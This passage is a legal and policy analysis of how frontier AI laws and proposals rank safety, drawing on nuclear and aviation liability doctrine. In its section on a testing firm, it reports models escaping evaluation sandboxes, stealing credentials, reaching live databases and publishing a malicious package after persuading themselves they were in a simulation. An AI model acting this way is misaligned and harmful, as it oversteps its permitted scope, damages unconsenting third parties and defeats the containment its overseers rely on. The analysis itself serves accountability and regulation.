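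Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the bar. Kodama and Chen describe the amended act as quite similar to SB 53, though it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

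Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow the same pattern as the enacted laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as laws with common requirements. In its proposal *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the state laws make developers publish frameworks without guaranteeing that they are adequate. ARI has a reason to stress this gap because it wants a stricter federal law, but its description of SB 53 is accurate. If ARI is also right about Illinois, SB 315 contains no priority rule either.

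*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### A limit that the developer sets in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify how far developers must mitigate the risks, so on its own it does not rank safety against other goals.

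The Code of Practice is more specific and requires each signatory to set and justify criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. These criteria are normally tiers of measurable capability, and the signatory must apply them with a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures to reduce them, which can include withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market.

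Like the American nuclear floor, the code's acceptance test sets a limit beyond which a company may not proceed, but the signatory proposes that limit. The test does not stop a company from considering its costs when it decides what "acceptable" means, whereas the D.C. Circuit forbade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider costs when it defines adequate protection. The European AI Office can challenge weak criteria, so the company does not have complete discretion.

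Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55, quoted in Kodama and Chen).

The code also contains commitments about how a company organises itself, much like the conditions in British nuclear licences. Signatories keep their risk management staff independent, give them enough resources and let employees challenge risk decisions. They must also give risk staff incentives to estimate risk correctly. This is useful because a team whose bonuses depend on launch dates will find it hard to report that a launch is dangerous.

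### The balance in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is the only one of these American texts that defines how much risk mitigation is enough. The bill requires mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, licensed private verifiers use this benchmark to assess very large developers. Other large developers must follow their own frameworks, as in California.

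The bill does not directly require even a very large developer to meet the benchmark. The developer must hire a verifier, open its records and respond to each assessment within 14 days, describing what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations. The fines in that part of the bill are for breaching duties like these. The bill also requires the Department of Commerce to make rules about when corrective action becomes mandatory. Those rules could force a developer to fix a model that falls short of the benchmark, but until they exist, the developer mainly has to explain its plans.

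Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the definition of that phrase does not mention benefits. In principle, the Secretary could therefore suspend a model that passes the balancing test. However, a verifier has to refer a model to the Secretary only if the model fails that test and also poses an imminent risk. The emergency power is therefore a rough minimum safeguard for extreme cases, and the balancing test governs the rest.

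The balance also differs from the NRC's cost-benefit test, which weighs one upgrade at a time. The FRONTIER Act compares the benefits of the whole model with all the remaining risk, without testing whether another safeguard would justify its cost.

### How a large benefit can justify a large risk

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring society $100 billion of benefits over its lifetime. With the current safeguards, the model has a 1 in 20 chance of helping somebody cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, a little below the values that US agencies use, the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 trillion ÷ 20 = $50 billion. The benefits are twice as large, so the mitigation is acceptable under the bill's definition.

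Now suppose the developer could add a $500 million safeguard that reduces the chance of disaster to 1 in 200. The expected loss would fall by $45 billion, to $5 billion, a reduction worth 90 times the safeguard's cost.

| Rule | Must the developer add the safeguard? |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute priority | Yes, because it reduces the risk |
| Floor | Yes, if the floor is anywhere below a 1 in 20 chance |
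| Reasonable practicability | Yes, because the cost is far smaller than the benefit |
| Plain balance for each safeguard | Yes, for the same reason |
| FRONTIER Act definition | No, because the model already passes |

A court applying Hand's formula to the bar New York abandoned would probably have required the safeguard too. In this case, the FRONTIER Act's definition is weaker than all four nuclear rules, because it lets the developer skip a cheap improvement on the basis of the model's total benefits.

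Under the definition, the highest acceptable chance of disaster is the benefit divided by the loss, which here is $100 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 10 per cent. If the developer doubles its forecast of the benefits, the acceptable chance doubles to 20 per cent. If it forecasts more than $1 trillion, the model would pass even if disaster were certain. A verifier would surely object long before that point, but it would have to challenge the forecast, because the definition sets no upper limit on risk.

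The bill does not define what counts as a benefit, and much depends on the definition. It does not specify whether the verifier should compare the new model with the developer's existing one or with having no model at all. If the existing model already provides $92 billion of the $100 billion, the new one adds only $8 billion under the first comparison, so it fails against an expected loss of $50 billion. The bill also has no rule about who benefits. Customers and shareholders could receive most of the $100 billion while the people at risk never use the product. The International Atomic Energy Agency's limits on individual risk are meant to prevent this problem.

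The definition also treats each model separately, so ten models could all pass even if each carried an independent 1 in 20 chance of such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

### The defenders' case

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks. He values its flexibility most, because technical criteria that suit today's models may be wrong or irrelevant for later ones. He would rather Congress set a general goal and let licensed experts work out how to measure it. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the sponsors' earlier draft "net-negative as written" but described the new bill as the best AI safety bill ever introduced.

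Other arguments also support weighing benefits against risks. Drug regulators approve medicines whose benefits outweigh their risks, because a ban on risky drugs would kill patients. A capable model might help design vaccines or find software flaws before criminals do, and a rule that ignored these benefits could make catastrophes more likely overall. The words "adequate to ensure" also allow a strict reading, under which a verifier that is very unsure about the risk could conclude that nothing yet ensures a favourable balance.

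Verifiers have a reason to read the definition strictly because Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to fail the benchmark. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

King's argument is a good reason to keep technical methods out of the statute, but Congress can do that and still limit the risk. American nuclear law has required "adequate protection" for decades while leaving the engineering to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The comparison with medicines is also weaker than it looks, because a patient can refuse a drug and usually gets both its benefit and its side effects, while people living near a biological attack cannot refuse the risk.

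The strongest argument for weighing a model's benefits against its risks is that the model may itself reduce catastrophic risk. A statute could allow for this by counting only benefits that reduce such risk. It would weigh a model's help in stopping epidemics against the risk that it helps someone start one, but would exclude advertising revenue.

### Four proposals for a federal standard

Three leading developers and ARI published plans for federal legislation in the summer of 2026. The plans differ most on who decides whether the remaining risk is too high.

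OpenAI's June blueprint would have companies put safeguards in place and explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend mitigations, but it could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under the blueprint, a developer that had done the required work and explained itself could therefore release a dangerous model without breaking a priority rule.

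OpenAI's tone was firmer by September, when its *AI policy window* called for mandatory, capability-based regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. A gate could require a model to pass an evaluation or only to undergo one. OpenAI's own post refers readers back to the June blueprint, which suggests the weaker meaning.

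Anthropic (2026) goes further in its Advanced AI Framework, which suggests that an agency could act when a risk assessment or an independent evaluation finds that a model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with its safeguards working. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. This test sets a floor because it does not consider the model's benefits. But Anthropic does not define "significant", and it presents the mechanism as one of several possible approaches rather than a firm recommendation. One optional safeguard against overreach would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

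Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes an industry-funded regulatory organisation under federal oversight, modelled on bodies such as the one that supervises American stockbrokers. According to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*, developers would at first follow their own frameworks and undergo yearly procedural audits. Substantive reviews could follow once the organisation had developed standards. Google thus leaves the new body to decide how to rank safety. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* notes that industry representatives would help govern that body, and argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

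ARI's proposal comes closest to a safety-first duty. Government would set binding minimum standards for every developer's framework. These would draw on what companies have shown to be feasible, but regulators could demand more. Where the parties dispute whether a mitigation is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they settle it. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as British nuclear law does.

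Each new set of standards must also provide at least the safety margin of the one before. ARI wants this rule because companies have weakened their own commitments. The rule would still let technical requirements relax as safety science improves, so long as the margin stays the same. But a regulator may set the margin too high by mistake, and the rule would then prevent lowering it, even with good evidence. Whether a margin is too high can also stay in dispute for a long time, as the debate over low doses of radiation shows. ARI's plan limits the damage by ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it.

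ARI's shorter piece, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, claims that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is fair for the American state laws but too sweeping for Europe, where signatories to the code may not proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

### What company directors may weigh

A company can also put safety first in its own charter. OpenAI accepted an unusually strong rule of this kind in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change, so it made commitments to them. One is that, on safety and security issues, the new company's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.

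OpenAI's directors must disregard profit when they decide safety questions, a rule closer to the 1987 nuclear ruling than anything in AI legislation. A committee of the foundation's board can also require safeguards and halt a release that company policy would otherwise allow.

OpenAI's mission, though, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors who ignore profit can still reason that an early release would do people enough good to justify the danger, which is much the same balance as in the FRONTIER Act. They could also argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. The rule changes which reasons the directors may use, but it sets no minimum level of safety. Somebody also has to decide whether a question is about safety, and a proposal to cut testing from six weeks to two might reach the board as a scheduling matter.

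Without such a commitment, Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, only to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Directors may give up profit for safety, but they do not have to put safety first. A disinterested director who makes an informed decision satisfies the duty unless no person of sound judgement would approve the decision. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2 per cent, can sue to enforce the duty, so members of the public endangered by a model cannot.

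### Why one company's priority may not last

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly stated in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

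The argument for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone loses its customers and researchers to companies that carry on, while another company still builds the dangerous model and the careful one has less influence over what happens next. A simple example shows why a pledge is hard to keep even if every company would like to keep it. Two equally advanced developers can each release a model now or wait six months to finish a safeguard. The table shows one company's profit after subtracting its share of the expected cost of accidents.

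| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company waits | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Company releases now | $8 billion | $3 billion |

The company earns more by releasing now, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had waited. One company's promise to wait does not solve this, because keeping it costs that company $2 billion if the rival releases.

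A law that binds both companies solves the problem. A guaranteed fine of more than $3 billion for releasing early would make waiting the better choice in both columns, as would a ban that the government could enforce. The competition argument is therefore a reason to put the priority on safety into law. Anthropic's policies in 2026 are at least consistent on this point. The company withdrew a promise that bound only itself, then published options for a law that would also bind its competitors.

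Lawmakers would still have to worry about developers outside their jurisdiction. If one of the two companies is in another country, a national law would bind only the other, which would still face a rival free to release first. But a company that uses this argument to justify releasing early needs to show that its rival would release regardless of what the company did. Rivals often hurry because the leader hurries, so a pause by the leader could slow them too. Every developer can also point to the others, and if all of them accept the excuse, none will delay.

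Another weakness of a pledge to put safety first only while a company has a clear lead is that it lapses when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A nuclear operator can usually shut down a reactor as a precaution without a rival using those weeks to build a permanent lead. AI developers cannot count on that, so a duty to put safety first has to come from outside the company.

According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. These actions show that a government can hold back two leading competitors in the same month. ARI calls this a licensing scheme in all but name and complains that the administration acts on unspecified criteria, so a developer cannot tell in advance how safe a model needs to be.

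### A model clause

A legislature that wanted a real safety-first duty could combine the American floor with the British test:

> (1) A large frontier developer shall not train, use or deploy a frontier model unless it has shown that the remaining catastrophic risk is below the regulator's limit.
>
> (2) In setting and applying the limit, the regulator and the developer shall disregard the cost of safeguards, the commercial value of the model and the conduct of competitors.
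>
> (3) Below the limit, the developer shall adopt every further safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
>
> (4) If the evidence does not show whether a model's risk is below the limit, the developer shall treat the risk as above the limit.

Suppose the regulator sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The model in the earlier example, with its 1 in 20 chance, would fail whatever its benefits, even after the $500 million safeguard. If the developer reduced the chance to 1 in 20,000, paragraph 3 would apply. A further safeguard that halved the chance would avoid $25 million of expected loss, so with a disproportion factor of ten the developer would have to spend up to $250 million on it.

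Choosing the form of the limit is the hardest part. A probability is easy to compare with other risks, but nobody can yet measure a 1 in 10,000 chance for a new model. The regulator could instead name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Inspectors can check those, but the list will quickly go out of date, and a developer could satisfy it while missing a danger nobody had thought of. The regulator must also decide whether the limit applies to each model or to everything a developer runs, because ten models that each just meet a limit carry nearly ten times the risk of one.

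Paragraph 2 excludes commercial value but does not mention a model's ability to prevent disasters. If the legislature excludes that too, the regulator may have to keep a useful defensive tool off the market, but if the legislature allows it, every developer will describe its model as a defensive tool. One compromise is to let the developer give such a model to selected hospitals or security teams under tighter controls, and to apply the ordinary risk limit to that release.

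The ban on considering competitors will be unpopular with any government that fears losing a race to another country. A legislature could allow exceptions in a national emergency if a named minister signs each one and publishes the reasons. Without an explicit exception, officials under pressure would be tempted to find that a risky model is below the limit, and the public would not know they had made an exception.

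Paragraph 4 could stop work altogether while the science is poor. This is easiest to defend for new releases, since people lose little by waiting for a model they do not yet have. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and power companies already depend on could cause harm, so the clause may need a different default for models in service, such as a return to the last version the developer had shown to be below the limit.

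## Responsibility that cannot be handed to others

The model clause places every duty on the developer, but a developer does not do all of its safety work itself. It rents servers from cloud companies, hires outside firms to test its models, lets customers modify them, and uses its own models to check other models. A non-delegable duty stays with the developer even when another party or a model performs the task, so the developer cannot excuse a failure by blaming whoever did the work.

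One reason to hold a developer responsible for its contractors' work is that contractors are often too small to pay for the harm they can cause. Suppose a testing firm could run a $100,000 check that lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by 1 in 1,000. The check avoids an expected loss of $500,000, so it is worth running. But a firm with assets of $5 million can lose at most $5 million, so the check is worth only $5,000 to the firm. A developer liable for the whole $500 million has a reason to pay for the check or require it in the contract.

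### The wording in nuclear and aviation rules

Principle 1 of the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* places prime responsibility for safety on "the person or organization responsible for" whatever creates the radiation risk. The licence holder keeps this responsibility for the lifetime of the plant, and it "cannot be delegated". Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have their own responsibilities, so the rule does not excuse a contractor's bad work. A footnote adds that an organisation without a licence is still responsible. The footnote is useful for AI because developers generally do not need a licence to train a model.

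The licence holder must also maintain the necessary competence, train people, and verify that designs and equipment are adequate. These duties apply long before anyone has to pay for damage, and a company has already failed in them if it has contracted out so much work that none of its own staff can judge the results. British nuclear regulators expect a licence holder to be an "intelligent customer", meaning one that understands what it is buying well enough to specify it, supervise it and reject it.

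Article 9 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires a state to place "prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation" on the licence holder and to take appropriate steps to see that the holder meets it. The preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety also rests with the state. Article 9 does not mention delegation, but Article 6 of the European Union's 2009 nuclear safety directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Community framework for nuclear safety* (2009), gives the licence holder prime responsibility and adds that "this responsibility cannot be delegated." A 2014 amendment made explicit that the responsibility covers contractors and subcontractors whose work might affect nuclear safety.

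American airlines are subject to a similar rule for maintenance. Section 121.363 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes an airline "primarily responsible" for the airworthiness of its aircraft and for the maintenance done on them. The airline may have someone else do the work, but "this does not relieve the certificate holder of the responsibility". Since 2015, a companion rule has required the airline to be directly in charge of the most important work done by outside firms.

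A duty on a company can still leave no individual feeling responsible. Part 5 of the same title therefore requires an airline to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. This executive signs the safety policy and must regularly review the airline's safety performance. Other managers can run the safety programme from day to day, but the executive controls the budget and so cannot blame anyone else for not funding a repair.

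### What the courts require

The leading British criminal case is *R v Associated Octel* (1996). Octel ran a chemical plant in Cheshire and had hired a specialist firm to repair a tank's lining. One of the firm's employees was cleaning the inside of the tank with acetone, a flammable solvent, when his lamp broke and set fire to the vapour, badly burning him. Octel argued that it did not control how an independent contractor did its work.

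The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an employer to conduct its "undertaking" so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose non-employees to health or safety risks. Lord Hoffmann held that this duty is the employer's own. If a contractor's work is part of the employer's undertaking, the employer must arrange for the contractor to do it safely. Repairing a factory's tanks on site was part of Octel's undertaking, but sending the office curtains to a dry cleaner would not have been.

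*Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) was a compensation claim over the severe brain damage a ten-year-old girl suffered during a school swimming lesson run by an outside company. The Supreme Court held that the council had a duty to ensure that whoever taught and supervised the lesson took care, rejecting the council's argument that it only had to choose a competent company. A later trial found that the poolside staff had been negligent, so the council was liable.

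Lord Sumption listed five features of such cases:

- The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
- An existing relationship places the victim in the defendant's care.
- The victim has no control over how the defendant provides that care.
- The defendant has handed an essential part of the care to somebody else.
- That person was negligent in the very task they took on.

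Lawyers distinguish non-delegable duties from two other rules that can also make a company liable when it was not at fault. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but it does not usually extend to independent contractors. Strict liability applies even when nobody was careless.

| Basis of the claim | What the victim must prove | Is the company liable for a contractor's mistake? |
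| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | The company itself was careless | Only if it chose, instructed or supervised the contractor carelessly |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong at work | Usually not |
| Non-delegable duty | Somebody was careless in doing the company's task | Yes |
| Strict liability | The activity caused the harm | Yes, even if the contractor was careful |

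Section 3 of the 1974 Act fits none of these rows exactly, because the prosecution need only prove that the employer exposed people to a risk. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to avoid exposing them. An employer that did so has a defence, whereas the council in *Woodland* had none once the poolside staff had been negligent.

### One defendant for a nuclear accident

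A non-delegable duty gives victims an additional defendant, but nuclear law goes further and directs their compensation claims to the operator of the installation, which lawyers call channelling. Under Article 3 of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), the operator is liable for nuclear damage once it is proved that an incident at the installation caused it, and victims do not have to show fault. Article 6 bars them from suing anyone except the operator and its insurer.

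If a faulty pump causes an accident at a nuclear plant, the neighbours claim from the operator and don't have to find out who made the pump. The operator can recover the money only from a manufacturer whose contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. Liability can move to another company in a few cases. For example, when one plant ships nuclear material to another, the receiving operator can take over liability under a written contract. The transport company does not become liable just because the accident happened on its lorry, unless national law treats it as the operator.

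According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's text, the treaty aims to compensate victims adequately and to let nuclear energy develop unhindered. Channelling liability to the operator serves both aims, because victims have an obvious defendant that must carry insurance, and hundreds of suppliers don't have to insure themselves against the same accident. Since 2022 the treaty has required member states to set the operator's liability at €700 million or more in most cases.

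The drawback of channelling liability to the operator is that a careless supplier may pay nothing. India's 2010 nuclear liability law gave operators a right to recover from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor companies were reluctant to sell there for years afterwards. Their reluctance suggests that channelling protects suppliers from a real cost. A legislature that channels liability therefore needs other ways to keep suppliers careful, such as inspections and duties placed directly on suppliers.

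### ValuJet Flight 592

On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet aircraft caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline, contracted out its heavy maintenance. One contractor, SabreTech, had removed old oxygen generators from other ValuJet aircraft. These canisters make oxygen for passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that produces intense heat, and many of the removed ones could still go off.

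The generators needed plastic safety caps before anyone moved them. SabreTech had no caps available, but its mechanics signed paperwork indicating that they had installed them. A shipping clerk then described the generators as empty, and ValuJet loaded them into the hold of Flight 592, although it had no authority to carry hazardous cargo. At least one generator went off and started the fire.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found three probable causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare, pack and label the generators properly. ValuJet had failed to oversee its contract maintenance. The FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board blamed the airline as well as its contractor, even though the contractor's staff had made the most obvious mistakes.

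ValuJet was already responsible for its contractors' work under section 121.363, but the rule alone did not make the airline supervise them. Federal prosecutors also charged the contractor, SabreTech, and three of its workers rather than ValuJet, and an appeals court later overturned all of SabreTech's convictions except one for failing to train its staff. The accident is a good argument for non-delegable responsibility, but it also shows that a regulator has to check whether a company is actually supervising the work.

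### Four developers and one testing firm

Four AI developers faced a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had all hired Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The test computers should have had no internet access, but some did, and the models broke into real companies. (OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face in July by escaping a different test environment.)

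The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered real systems. In four of them, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

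In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had noted that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

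Irregular supplied the scenarios and the test environment, but Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic had also switched off the misuse filters that protect the public versions of its models. It had a good reason, since such tests are supposed to measure what a model can do without the filters, but Anthropic says they would have blocked the attacks. Without them, safety depended largely on how well Irregular's test environment was isolated, and neither company checked this well enough.

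#### What the companies said

A Meta spokesperson blamed the company's partner, telling CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) after another news outlet revealed it.

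Meta's statement may well be accurate, but it would not be a defence to a non-delegable duty. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) took much the same view in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She asked who at Meta could authorise tests with reduced safeguards and whether Meta's own staff had watched them in real time. Aviation has an accountable executive so that it is clear who holds this kind of authority before an accident happens.

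Anthropic said that measures on both sides could have prevented the intrusions, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is close to what prime responsibility requires, though the company was making a promise about future work, not admitting legal liability. It stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and said it would expand its monitoring and check its suppliers more rigorously.

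Google's models entered three companies' systems during testing in May. In TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Google's Heather Adkins says that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google worked with its partner on changes "they've now made" to their testing. Google confirmed the breaches in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. It said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that it did not need to make a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

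Gemini had already guessed a password or used somebody's leaked login details by the time it stopped, so stopping only limited the damage after the containment had failed. The public also had to wait to learn of the breaches. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but they disclosed the breaches separately and Google came last.

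Irregular's account did little to settle who was at fault. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the firm attributed the clash of company names to "human oversight" and argued that the cases were not materially separate incidents because they came from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. A non-delegable duty would avoid this argument, because each developer would be responsible for what its own model did, even if others had made the same mistake.

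#### Could the victims use existing law?

The companies that the models attacked would struggle to rely on *Woodland* because they had no earlier relationship with the developers and were never in their care. English law has a separate exception for contractors who do exceptionally dangerous work, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal limited it to work that stays dangerous whatever precautions people take. Sealing the test network would probably have prevented these intrusions, so the exception is a poor fit. *Octel* does not help directly either, because section 3 covers risks to health and safety, which data theft does not usually create.

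Victims could still claim that a developer was itself negligent, for example by removing its filters without checking the network. They would need evidence of what each company knew and agreed to, most of which is in private contracts and logs. The main reason to write a statutory duty instead of waiting for the courts is that victims would not have to gather this evidence.

### Testers, hosts and modifiers

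Under this duty, a developer would be liable for testing mistakes whether its own staff or an outside firm made them, so it could not reduce its liability by doing every test itself. This weakens the objection that the duty would discourage outside testing and deprive the public of an independent opinion. The current situation is arguably worse, because a developer can have an outside firm run its most dangerous tests and then blame the firm.

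More seriously, a developer that closely supervises a tester could also influence the results. The contract can separate supervision from control over the findings. The developer should check the network, set the limits of the test and be able to stop it, while the tester chooses the questions, scores the answers and decides what to publish. Anthropic suggests that telling Claude which systems were out of bounds would probably have kept it off the internet, and such an instruction would not have affected the tester's independence.

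Cloud hosts are harder to supervise. If thieves steal a model's weights through a weakness in a rented data centre, the developer should answer for the theft, because it chose where to store them. But it may have little power to inspect a host that is one of the world's largest technology companies. It can still encrypt the weights, negotiate for audits and refuse a host that will not provide evidence of its security. The host should also have duties of its own, as nuclear contractors do, particularly if it sells access to the model and is the only company that knows who the customers are.

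Under European guidance on the EU AI Act, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original's training did. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, the modifier takes on the provider's duties only above 10^26. This threshold identifies companies that have done substantial new training, but it is a poor measure of danger because a modifier can remove every safeguard while staying far below it. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with one graphics processor and less than $200.

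The case for keeping the developer responsible is strong when a customer modifies a model through the developer's own service, because the developer can see the customer's training data, test the result and withdraw access. The customer should answer for what it does with the model, but selling a fine-tuning service should not end the developer's duty.

### When a model does the safety work

Developers also give safety tasks to their own models, such as writing tests, searching logs and grading other models' answers, partly because of the volume of work. If a person needed ten minutes to read each of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, reading them all would take about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days, which seems hard to do without automated tools.

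Vicarious liability does not fit delegation to an AI model, because a model is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong. Even the *Woodland* rule is hard to apply, since it depends on the negligence of the person who did the task. A court could ask whether a careful human would have made the same mistake, but models fail in ways that people do not. The *Octel* approach works better, because the court would ask whether the developer had done everything reasonably practicable to make its arrangements safe, and the model would be one of those arrangements.

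Legal responsibility will not help much if the person who signs off the work cannot judge it. ValuJet's contractor had signatures for safety caps that nobody had fitted. An executive who approves a model's review of 141,006 runs is in a similar position unless somebody tests the model. One good test is to plant known intrusions among the logs and count how many the model finds. Rereading a random sample is not enough, because only six runs contained an intrusion and a sample of 1,000 would have about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them.

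California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so the law removes one defence without creating a new duty.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, drafted a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Under section 4, "it shall not be a defense that the AI model acted autonomously", unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

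The bill would make every frontier developer that contributed to the model liable for the whole loss. Suppose a base model's developer caused 70 per cent of a $2 billion disaster and a second developer, which trained the model further, caused the rest. Victims could collect all $2 billion from the second developer, which could then claim $1.4 billion from the first. If the first were bankrupt, the second would bear the full cost. This would give developers a strong reason to check each other's work carefully.

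The bill would exempt deployers, cloud hosts, testing suppliers and ordinary users from liability if they are independent of the developers. This resembles nuclear channelling, but victims could still sue these parties under other laws. The bill also does not require insurance, so a developer might be liable for more than it could pay.

The bill would also void any contract that makes an outside party reimburse a developer for this liability. This is meant to stop developers from using their bargaining power to pass the cost to small customers. But the ban also covers evaluators, so a developer could not use such a contract to recover money from an evaluator that carelessly left a test network open. Airlines and nuclear operators can recover money from contractors without escaping their own duty. A narrower ban would protect customers and still let developers recover money from suppliers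 at fault.

### Rules that soften responsibility

A safe harbour has the opposite effect and protects a company that has met a set condition. An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models under the attorney general's supervision. A developer facing a claim for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. Legislators later amended the bill, so this version illustrates how a safe harbour can work but is not a guide to current California law.

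Supporters of safe harbours argue that certification gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny that no law requires. It would also give them a clear standard, whereas under negligence law they might learn only after a disaster that they should have done more. These are real benefits, especially for smaller companies that cannot afford years of litigation.

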